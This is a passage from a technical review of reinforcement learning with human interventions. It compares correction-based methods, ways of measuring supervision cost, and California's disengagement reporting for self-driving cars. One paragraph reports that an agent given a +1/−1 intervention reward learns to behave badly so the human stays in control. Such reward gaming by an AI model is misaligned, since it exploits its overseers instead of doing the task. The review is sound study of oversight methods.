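$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a^{\text{supervisor}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a^{\text{agent}}) + \delta,$$

and about 0.05 otherwise. The table shows the results for the least skilled supervisors, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

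| Simulated task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed these supervisors because they were much better at choosing when to intervene than at choosing actions. Most of the advantage disappeared when the interventions came at random. A less accurate $Q^{\text{ref}}$ also reduced performance.

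A theorem in the same paper makes the dependence on judgement explicit. Let $V^*$ be the best possible return, $V^{\text{sup}}$ the return of the supervisor's own actions, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ the return of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement. For a policy that maximises the intervention reward,

$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{sup}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

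where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from those of the two reference policies. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, which makes the last term 0.5. If the supervisor's actions lose 40 points out of 100 but the policy behind their judgement loses only 5, the bound for RLIF is 5.5 points. The corresponding bound for DAgger is 40.5, because it depends only on the supervisor's actions.

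The theorem assumes that neither the supervisor's own policy nor the reference policy would trigger avoidable interventions. People who react late violate the model behind the theorem, and long delays made RLIF fail in Pronovost and colleagues' lunar-lander tests. RLIF did work with a real person on two slower tasks. In 20 minutes, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

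### Proxy value propagation

RLIF ignores what the human did during the takeover, except as experience for the critic. Proxy value propagation (PVP) uses both the human's action and the one the human rejected. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the two values directly. On steps under human control, the critic minimises

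$$L_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a^{\text{human}})-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a^{\text{proposed}})+1\big)^2\Big].$$

A second loss, which covers all steps and contains no reward, passes these values back to earlier states:

$$L_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and the action before it gets about 0.98. The formula uses the best next action, so the step that led the agent into danger is valued the same way. PVP marks the rejected action as bad but doesn't directly penalise the choices that led up to it.

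A seemingly simpler scheme, which gives the human's action a reward of +1 and the rejected action a reward of −1, can use only the +1 in the update. The rejected action never reaches the environment, so it has no next state from which to calculate a target. In a preliminary test, the agent failed to learn however much the human helped. Peng, Mo and colleagues explain that an agent can maximise this reward by behaving badly all the time, so that the human stays in control.

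The main experiment used a driving simulator and a real person with a keyboard. After 40,000 steps, PVP agents reached the destination in 86% of test drives. The human controlled 14,600 of those steps, and the car crashed about 77 times during training. Ordinary PPO without a supervisor reached 69%, as in the HACO study. Without $L_{\text{TD}}$, PVP's success rate was only 22%, so the method depended heavily on passing the values back to other states.

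The comparison with other human-supervised methods is less reliable. HACO succeeded in 14% of the test drives, although Li and colleagues had reported 83% in the same simulator with fewer training steps. The control device may explain part of the difference, since the human supervisors in the earlier study used a steering wheel. The comparison also seems to rely on a single training run for most of the rival methods, and it uses each method's best checkpoint.

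### Extending a correction to nearby states

A correction covers only the states in which the human was in control. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents PPL, a method that extends each correction to states the agent would probably have reached next. PPL is also meant to reduce the effort of watching for mistakes. It assumes that the corrections are good.

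Every ten steps, or once a second, the software shows the supervisor where the car will go if it keeps repeating its proposed action. If the predicted path ends in a crash, the supervisor takes over. PPL then assumes that the same correction would also have been better than the rejected action in the next $L$ predicted states, and adds this loss for each of them:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^{\text{human}}\mid \tilde s) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(a^{\text{proposed}}\mid \tilde s)\Big).$$

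Here $\tilde s$ is a predicted state, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the human's action more likely relative to the rejected one. PPL also imitates the human's actual steps. It has no reward or critic, so it is imitation learning, but it reuses old corrections as off-policy methods do.

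A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous states, but the copied correction becomes less appropriate. A sharp left turn that avoids an obstacle now may be wrong half a second later. In the driving simulator, performance was best with $L = 4$.

After 10,000 steps with a human supervisor, which took 12 minutes, PPL succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for PVP. It also needed fewer steps of human control, 2,900 compared with 4,900. In an ablation with a simulated supervisor, removing the preference loss, and with it the extra labels, reduced success from 81% to 42%.

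All of PPL's experiments took place in simulators. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) tests a similar idea on real robots. The operator sees the robot's planned motion and intervenes before a mistake happens. Policies trained on these early corrections made fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on corrections made after a mistake.

### Inconsistent and imprecise corrections

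People can correct a robot well in some situations and badly in others. When operators hung a decorative knot on a small hook, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements near the hook varied widely. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use this variation to decide how closely the robot should follow the human in each state. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human's actions, with mean $\mu_h(s)$ and spread $\sigma_h(s)$, and imposes the limit

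$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - \mu_h(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma_h(s).$$

A network adjusts a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, and the policy minimises

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-\mu_h(s)\rVert^2}{1+\lambda(s)} .$$

If $\lambda(s)$ is 0, the robot follows the critic alone. If $\lambda(s)$ is 3, the critic's term has a weight of one quarter and the imitation term has a weight of three quarters.

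Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with real robot arms and measured success, intervention rate and episode length. They report that it reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. In the final tests of the knot task, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 trials and HIL-SERL in none. Zhao and colleagues let the robots move and rotate much more freely than earlier studies had, which partly explains why HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its original experiments.

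Another SiLRI experiment compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. SiLRI averaged about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and the gap between the two operators was much bigger for HG-DAgger. This test had only two training runs per method and did not include HIL-SERL. SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, so if an operator makes the same mistake every time, the limit is tight and keeps the policy close to the mistake.

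Some corrections are safe but do little for the task. A supervisor who sees a robot about to hit something may simply pull it back. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each intervention as a comparison between the human's action and the rejected one. They add this loss to an ordinary off-policy update:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a^{\text{human}}\rVert - \lVert a - a^{\text{proposed}}\rVert\big),$$

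where $a$ is the current policy's action. It moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The weight $\beta(s)$ comes from a network. In states where the human intervened, its training target is

$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a^{\text{human}}) - Q(s,a)\big),$$

so the human's influence weakens once the policy's action is as good. Elsewhere the target is zero. The task reward is 0 or 1, so with an accurate critic, and ignoring the bonus for varied behaviour, the difference in values lies between −1 and 1. The target then ranges only from 0.27 to 0.73, so the weight can't switch off poor corrections completely.

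The tests covered three tasks on a real robot arm.

| Task | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

The most relevant result for safety comes from a second version of the sandbag task, where the operator always moved the robot to a safe area instead of closer to the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. The success rate of a method that mostly imitates corrections therefore drops more when the supervisor only prevents harm. The value-based target for $\beta(s)$ may matter less than the comparison itself. On the bell task, a constant target of 0.5 also gave 100% success, though the robot was slightly slower.

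A correction can also be precise in one direction and careless in another. *BEE* deals with this for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The large model stays fixed, and a small policy learns to adjust its proposals. Another network predicts the average human correction and its spread $\sigma_i$ for each part of the action. The policy must then keep

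$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

below a limit, where $D$ is the number of parts and $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected value. If a joint's position is 0.3 away from the prediction, it contributes 9 to the sum when the spread is 0.1, but only 1 when the spread is 0.3. In a phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections did vary about threefold between the arm's joints.

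Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE averaged 91% success, compared with 39% for the unadjusted model and 58% for RLT, a similar method without the correction network. On the real tasks, BEE also needed less human control. The intervention rate for hanging up a snack packet, for example, was 17%, compared with 62% for RLT. Each success rate comes from three rounds of 20 trials, and the reported variation is between these rounds, not between training runs.

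BEE logs the model's proposed action alongside the human's correction. On the snack task, a correction network without the proposal as input worked worse than no correction network. The distinction between proposed and executed actions therefore matters off-policy too, even though the critic can learn from executed actions alone.

Another approach is to make the critic more cautious. *GAINS* (2026) predicts a range of possible returns for each action and chooses actions by the lower end of that range. It reports less unsafe exploration than earlier intervention-based methods. The main results for SiLRI, OHP-RL and BEE are success rates, intervention rates and speed, so they are better evidence of efficient learning than of safety.

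### Comparison with PPO

The results suggest that replaying corrections reduces how much data an agent needs, but they don't measure by how much. In the PVP experiment, PPO did worse despite having 25 times as many steps, but it learned without human help. None of the experiments described here ran a direct test, in which both algorithms would get the same corrections from the same people.

A replay buffer also protects against forgetting. While training PVP, Peng, Mo and colleagues noticed that a car could forget how to pull away from a standstill, even though the human had shown it several times, because those few steps were mixed in with thousands of others. Drawing half of each batch from the human's data solved the problem. PPO has no replay buffer, and the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues, trained with a method related to PPO, seemed to forget dangers in much the same way.

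PPO is less biased when takeovers depend only on the state, because masking then adds no systematic error. An off-policy method relies more heavily on its critic, because its policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimated value. If the critic overestimates the value of an untried action, the policy shifts towards it. Drawing half of each batch from human data also gives extra weight to states that the agent may rarely reach by itself.

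Stability is harder to compare. PPO relies on clipping, whereas the algorithm behind both RLIF and HIL-SERL trains several critics and normalises the signals inside their networks. SiLRI also slowed its multiplier network's learning to one hundredth of the speed of its other networks, because $\lambda(s)$ could otherwise grow very large and disrupt training.

Random actions can make an agent hard to supervise. PPO chooses its actions at random during training, whereas PVP normally uses a policy without randomness. When Peng, Mo and colleagues added randomness to PVP in a second driving simulator, its success rate fell from 73% to 20%, and the human had to control almost twice as many steps. The supervisors found the car's sudden swerves hard to react to. But removing the randomness from HACO didn't help, so randomness isn't always the main problem.

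PPO is most attractive when a simulator can generate experience quickly. A simulator can run a thousand robots at once, so PPO can discard each batch of data and collect the next in seconds. Zhao and colleagues observe that most recent reinforcement learning with large robot models uses PPO and takes place in simulation. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) provides software for this with PPO and GRPO, another on-policy method, which compares several attempts at the same task instead of training a critic. With GRPO, a robot model's average success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 42% to 98%. But a person who watches one of a thousand robots sees only 0.1% of the data, so training at this scale needs automatic supervisors.

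Some recent systems do combine PPO with outside help. HI-PPO uses live human takeovers, while *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a large robot model as an automatic teacher that suggests actions at selected steps. PPO adds a loss for disagreeing with the suggestions, and the weight of this loss decreases as training continues. The teacher never takes control, so all the data come from PPO's own actions and stay on-policy, but the teacher also can't prevent an accident.

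*Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) combines live human corrections with a simpler learning rule, rejection sampling, which keeps successful attempts and trains the policy to repeat them. This requires neither a probability ratio nor a critic, so it avoids the main difficulties of both PPO and value-based methods. However, because failed attempts are discarded, the policy doesn't learn from them which actions to avoid, and that may be the most useful part of an intervention for safety.

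## Measuring what supervision costs

Studies that train robot arms with human corrections often compare methods by intervention rate, which leaves out the time a supervisor spends watching. If a supervisor works for an hour and takes the controls for three minutes of it, the intervention rate is only 5%.

### One run, seven measures

Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 steps at ten steps a second, which takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds. One person watches throughout and takes control 20 times, for 30 steps each. In a second version, the person takes control 200 times, for 3 steps each.

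| Measure | 20 takeovers of 30 steps | 200 takeovers of 3 steps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions | 20 | 200 | How long each one lasts |
| Intervention rate | 6% | 6% | How often the person has to react |
| Time in control | 60 s | 60 s | The watching between takeovers |
| Time spent watching, including takeovers | 16 min 40 s | 16 min 40 s | How demanding the work is |
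| Switches of attention, to steering and back | 40 | 400 | How hard each switch is |
| Reported workload | Unknown until someone asks | Probably higher | Differences in how people use the scale |
| Money, at $30 an hour | $8.33 | $8.33 | Fatigue and unpaid work |

The numbers of interventions and attention switches both rise tenfold, and the reported workload would probably rise too. The other four measures stay the same, so a study that reported only those four would make the two runs look equally easy to supervise.

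A person could hardly manage the second version, which requires a 0.3-second takeover every five seconds. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the human needed 0.8 seconds to judge a single observation. A program can easily intervene this often, so a simulated supervisor's low intervention rate may come from a pattern of interventions that no person could follow.

Workload is the only one of the seven that can't be calculated from the training log. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens. The ratings are useful for comparing methods within one study, but less useful across studies with different people and tasks.

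None of these measures includes resets or preparation, such as recording demonstrations, unless the researchers decide to count them.

### The price of a useful example

In the Atari experiment, a person supervised only until there were enough examples to train the Blocker, the classifier that took over the job. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time for such a scheme as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

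Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples that the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Each example of a catastrophe therefore cost a little over two minutes of human time.

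Supervision took this little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or 22 hours per example. The total is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

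Each useful example thus takes more human time to collect as the agent becomes safer. The share of actions that the human blocks is $1/\rho$, so it falls from 0.6% to 0.001% as the agent improves. The human still has to judge every observation, and so finds 600 times fewer catastrophes per hour of work. The drop in the block rate therefore doesn't mean that supervision takes less work. An agent that learns from less data can also make useful examples slower to collect, because it stops making the mistakes sooner.

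This matters because the designer may still want a Blocker for the careful agent. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent trained in a similar environment might behave differently in the new one.

Large savings have to come from $\rho$ or $N_{\text{cat}}$, because quicker judgements would not be enough. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs more than 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed, supervising the careful agent would take two weeks of continuous work. One suggestion is to use an agent that looks for catastrophes early in training, perhaps after practising this in a simulator. If it attempted one every 20 observations, the 120 examples would take 32 minutes. The supervisor would have to be more attentive, however, to block six catastrophes in every 120 observations without missing one.

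The number of examples needed depends on how varied the dangers are. The forbidden zone in Pong is a simple concept, and 120 examples were enough. Saunders and colleagues suggest that people could also explain what made an action catastrophic, which might reduce the number of examples needed, but each one would take longer.

### Burden and budget in ThriftyDAgger

Watching time matters less if the robot asks for help and the supervisor can do something else in between. The cost then depends on how often the robot asks, how long each takeover lasts and how long it takes the person to switch tasks. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine these into a single measure of burden:

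$$B = C \cdot (L + I).$$

In this formula, $C$ is the expected number of takeovers per episode and $I$ is the expected number of steps per takeover. $L$ is the delay from switching to human control and back, also in steps.

The formula gives the two versions of the invented run different burdens when switching takes time. If each switch there and back takes five seconds, or 50 steps, 20 long takeovers give a burden of $20 \times (50 + 30) = 1{,}600$ steps, or 160 seconds. With 200 short takeovers, the burden is $200 \times (50 + 3) = 10{,}600$ steps, or 1,060 seconds. This is longer than the run itself, so watching from start to finish would take the person less time. With no switching delay, both versions have a burden of 600 steps.

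Hoque and colleagues want to keep the burden below a limit, but this is hard to optimise directly. Their method, ThriftyDAgger, instead lets the supervisor set an intervention budget $\alpha_h$, the share of steps on which the robot should request help. It works as follows:

1. Five copies of the policy each propose an action. The more they disagree, the more novel the state.
2. A value function estimates the robot's chance of completing the task. Risk is one minus this estimate.
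3. After each episode, the software looks at all the states the robot has visited and sets a threshold for novelty and another for risk. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is at the 99th percentile.
4. The robot requests help when either threshold is exceeded. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median of the visited states.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A person supplied 30 demonstrations and then supervised each method for 10,000 steps. The comparison included HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to intervene, and two methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, that request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the human's. SafeDAgger switches control between the robot and the human often, while LazyDAgger keeps the human in control for longer.

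| Method | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

With a budget of 1%, the human was in control for 42% of the ThriftyDAgger run. The budget limits how often control switches to the human, but the strict rule for returning control to the robot makes each takeover long. The total switching rate can also exceed the budget, because the novelty and risk thresholds each get the full budget. Novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%.

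Whether this is a heavy burden depends on the switching delay, $L$. The burden over the whole run is the number of takeovers times $L$, plus the steps under human control. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's if $L$ is more than about 10 steps, and lower than HG-DAgger's if $L$ is more than about 61. LazyDAgger has the lowest burden of the four at any delay, because it had the fewest takeovers and the fewest human steps. ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it also received more than twice as much human data during the run as any other method.

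The formula does not count steps that the supervisor only watches. This favours HG-DAgger, whose supervisor had to watch the 8,295 steps on which the robot acted alone. Steps are also hard to convert into hours, because the simulator paused during takeovers until the person pressed a key.

### One person and several robots

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the three methods in which robots request help, participants played a card-matching game until a request came. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously instead of playing. Each session lasted 350 steps. The last row of the table gives the number of completed tasks divided by the number of human actions.

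| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Tasks per 100 human actions | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.1 |

This time ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest human actions as well as the fewest takeovers. The card game directly measures how much supervision reduced participants' other work. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that HG-DAgger was tiring because people had to monitor three robots, and SafeDAgger because it interrupted them so often.

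Robots that share one supervisor also have to wait their turn for help, and measuring only human time leaves out this wait. The average robot was idle for 11% of the session under SafeDAgger and 7% under ThriftyDAgger.

The last row of the table is a simple return on effort. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose such a measure, Return on Human Effort, for groups of people who supervise larger fleets of robots. In a simulation with 100 robots, their method for assigning people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the comparison methods. They also tested block pushing with four real robot arms and two remote supervisors.

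The return on effort depends heavily on what counts as effort. HG-DAgger's supervisors completed 2.6 tasks per 100 actions they took, but only 1.5 per 100 steps they watched, because they watched all 350 steps. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the operation. A fleet that completes 100 tasks with 10 minutes of help has twice the return of one that completes 300 tasks with an hour of help, but a warehouse operator with expensive robots might prefer the second.

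What counts as a return matters just as much for safety. If only completed tasks count, a robot can improve the ratio by risking a crash instead of asking for help. The designer has to subtract the cost of accidents from the return or report accidents separately.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often the safety driver took control. The old rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Journalists and campaigners often use these counts to calculate miles driven per disengagement.

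Miles per disengagement can change a lot from year to year. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated from the state's data that the company Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025 and 103 in 210,544 miles in 2024. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the totals don't show whether the software got worse, the routes got harder or the drivers became more cautious.

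The companies also count their own disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the result a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. Claims Journal (2020) reported that some of the companies with the most test miles had questioned the data's value.

The data also leave out a lot of driving. The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, but exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any driving under a deployment permit (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026). When a company moves from testing to a commercial service, its new miles no longer appear, so the reports can omit the most mature systems. The department says the reports are not designed for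 comparing companies.

The number of disengagements, like the number of takeovers in a training run, leaves out the time people spend watching. Nuro's cars had 244 disengagements in 2025. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour and always had a driver on board, the drivers watched for about 6,300 hours, or about 26 hours per disengagement.

In April 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with other measures, though some provisions take effect later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven among the new data, along with expanded collision reports. Reporting requirements depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to Inside Global Tech.

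Among the new counts, takeovers in response to a system failure are the closest to disengagements. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says it dropped the old count because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, which is broader than the rule's own definition. Given this inconsistency, it is not surprising that companies also differed on what to count.

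The rule changed partly because stakeholders argued that the old one would lead to burdensome reports of harmless events. The new rule may well give regulators a clearer picture of equipment failures, but it makes the data less useful for measuring supervision. A cautious driver's takeover requires attention even if nothing has malfunctioned. Depending on how companies interpret "malfunction", the new count could also exclude cases where a car's software works as designed but chooses a bad manoeuvre. In reinforcement learning, bad choices of this kind are the usual reason for an intervention.

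Hard braking is easier to count consistently because a sensor can detect it without anyone judging whether the driver needed to step in. The version proposed in February 2026 covers braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more.

Driverless cars can still need human work. The new rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who only gives the car information or a new goal. An assistant never takes the controls, so a count of takeovers would miss this work. For driverless testing and deployment, companies must describe what triggers a request for assistance, how long a response takes, and the average and longest delays in the connection. These delays are part of ThriftyDAgger's $L$.

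### Charging the intervener

A designer can reduce unnecessary interventions by making them costly for whoever intervenes. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, do this with two learning programs. The Task Agent pursues the reward, and the Safety Agent can override it. Both propose an action at each step, and a learned gate decides which one to carry out. If $\ell_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $g_t$ is 1 when the Safety Agent is in control, the Safety Agent maximises

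$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,(-\ell_t - c\,g_t),$$

where $c$ is a positive charge for each step of intervention.

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of $c$. This equation and the paper's algorithm both subtract a positive $c$, so interventions are penalized. A later passage on training the gate adds $c$ to the reward for intervening, so using a positive $c$ there would reward the gate for intervening as often as possible. The proofs also add $c$, but one of them assumes that $c$ is negative, which agrees with the equation above.

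Ignoring discounting, a one-step intervention is worthwhile if it reduces the expected safety cost by more than the charge $c$. In one test, the agent had to find a route through a network where each visit to an unsafe point had a one-half probability of incurring a cost of 100. The charge was 5, so an intervention had to lower the probability of incurring that cost by more than five percentage points. In Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares that cost 10, the charge was 0.1, so the threshold was one percentage point.

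In simulated tests with no human involved, DESTA had lower safety costs than PPO and several constrained methods. The value of $c$ was chosen for each task. A designer could base $c$ on the price of a supervisor's time, but would then have to put accidents on the same scale. The Safety Agent has to learn what is dangerous from the safety costs it encounters, so at the start of training it can't replace a person who prevents real accidents.

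The charge has a different purpose from the penalties on a learning agent. In DESTA, the Task Agent is not penalized when the Safety Agent overrides it, and it receives the reward for the safe action. It therefore has no direct incentive to learn to act safely on its own, so the Safety Agent has to remain in place after training.

### Handing interventions to software

Software can also take over the steering. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give fatigue, inconsistent reaction times and labour costs as reasons to replace the human. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the robot's position with a single recorded demonstration. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from the relevant part of the path, the software guides it back, unless this would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the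 software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In tests without random starting positions, these interventions stop permanently once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten.

On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which uses live human corrections. A person still had to record the demonstration, choose two recovery points on it and label successes during training.

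*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) adds a learned scheduler that chooses between three controllers at each decision point: the policy being trained, a correction towards a recorded demonstration, and a routine that combines programmed movements with estimates of where the objects are. The scheduler learns from the task reward minus two penalties, one for each call to either of the last two controllers and one that grows with how long the chosen controller runs. These penalties roughly correspond to the number and length of takeovers in ThriftyDAgger's burden.

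The table shows averages over five tasks with a real robot arm. UniIntervene is an earlier version whose intervention rules stay fixed during training.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The share of human control AutoSERL needed ranged from 0.1% for inserting a tube to 34% for folding a towel. In one failed attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed on nothing and the software guided it, still empty, along the demonstrated path. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

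UniIntervene++ trained on the ring task for 131 minutes, during which a person steered for about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's intervention rate, a person would have steered for 51 minutes in the same training time. UniIntervene++ also had a higher success rate.

However, the robot needed about as much help as before, with the work moving from the human to the software. With UniIntervene++, the human and the software together controlled 56% of the steps, close to the 54% the human controlled with HIL-SERL. The robot did need less help as training went on. On the ring task, the share of time under the policy's control rose from 36% to 91%.

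A person was also available to override the robot, mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The scheduler regularly tests the policy by running it without assistance, and a human takeover is one of the events that can end a test. The share of human-controlled steps doesn't show whether someone had to watch for all 131 minutes or only the first few.

Some human effort may also have shifted to before training. Without the routine of programmed movements, the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested. Preparing such a routine for a new task takes work that an intervention rate doesn't include.

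### What a study should report

To compare the cost of supervision between studies, readers need at least the following:

1. **Attended time.** The hours during which someone had to watch or be ready to act, added up over all supervisors. Preparation, labelling and resets should have their own totals.
2. **Takeovers.** Their number, the total time under human control, and the typical and longest duration. These should cover failed episodes too. The main results for ThriftyDAgger include only successful ones, to avoid distortion from the limit on episode length, but supervisors also work during failures.
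3. **Speed.** The number of steps per second, and whether the software slowed down or paused for the human.
4. **Freedom between takeovers.** Whether the supervisor could do other work, and how long it took to respond to a request.
5. **Change over time.** The same figures for the early, middle and late parts of training.
6. **Harm despite supervision.** Every accident, including those in episodes that the researchers later removed from the training data.
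7. **The supervisors.** How many there were, how experienced they were, and whether any of them was a program.

Most of the data needed to measure supervision cost is already in an ordinary training log, if the log records who was in control at each step. Attended time usually needs a separate record. It is better to report hours than money, because wages differ between places and readers can apply their own rates. A workload questionnaire is also useful when several people take part, but a single researcher's rating of their own system is weak evidence.

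Partial reporting can still be useful. Readers can use the step counts and training time in the HACO driving study to calculate an intervention rate of 28% and about 14 minutes of human driving, although the person had to pay attention for the whole session.

A complete entry for the first version of the invented run could be short: "One experienced supervisor watched for 16 minutes 40 seconds in real time, at ten steps a second, with no other task. The supervisor took over 20 times for 3 seconds each, 14 times in the first third of training and once in the last third. No collisions occurred. Preparation took 40 minutes and resets took 5 minutes."

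## What simulated results can and cannot show about safety

A study can simulate the world in which the agent acts, the supervisor who watches it, or both.

| | Human supervisor | Simulated supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | HACO, HI-PPO | The drone's main test, SAILR |
| Real world | The real-drone trial, HIL-SERL | AutoSERL, UniIntervene++ (with a human as backup) |

Failures in simulation are harmless, so researchers can let an unsupervised agent crash thousands of times and compare it directly with a supervised one. They can also test every method on the same obstacles, repeat each run with several random seeds, and remove one component of a method at a time.

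A simulated supervisor applies the same rule to every method and can work for days. In *Q-OIL*, each method trained for 100,000 steps per simulated task when a program supervised it, but only 8,000 or 12,000 steps when people did.

### How simulated supervisors differ from people

A simulated supervisor needs a gate and a source of corrections. Wang and colleagues trained their drone's gate on human decisions and took the corrections from a route planner. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used one policy for both jobs in a driving simulator. They trained this policy with PPO for 20 million steps, and it took over whenever it assigned the learner's action a probability below 0.05.

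This supervisor crashed in about 10% of its own drives. Its gate also measured disagreement with the supervisor rather than danger, so it could override a safe but unusual manoeuvre or allow a dangerous one that the supervisor would have chosen.

In the driving tests of PPL, Cai and colleagues used a takeover rule more closely tied to safety. Their program took over if the car was predicted to crash or leave the road within the next second, or if it was driving too slowly. The prediction normally came from the simulator itself, so it was much more accurate than a person's could be.

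Fatigue does not affect these programs, but *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people give less and lower-quality feedback as training goes on. The survey covers people who rate an agent's actions, so the effect on takeovers could differ.

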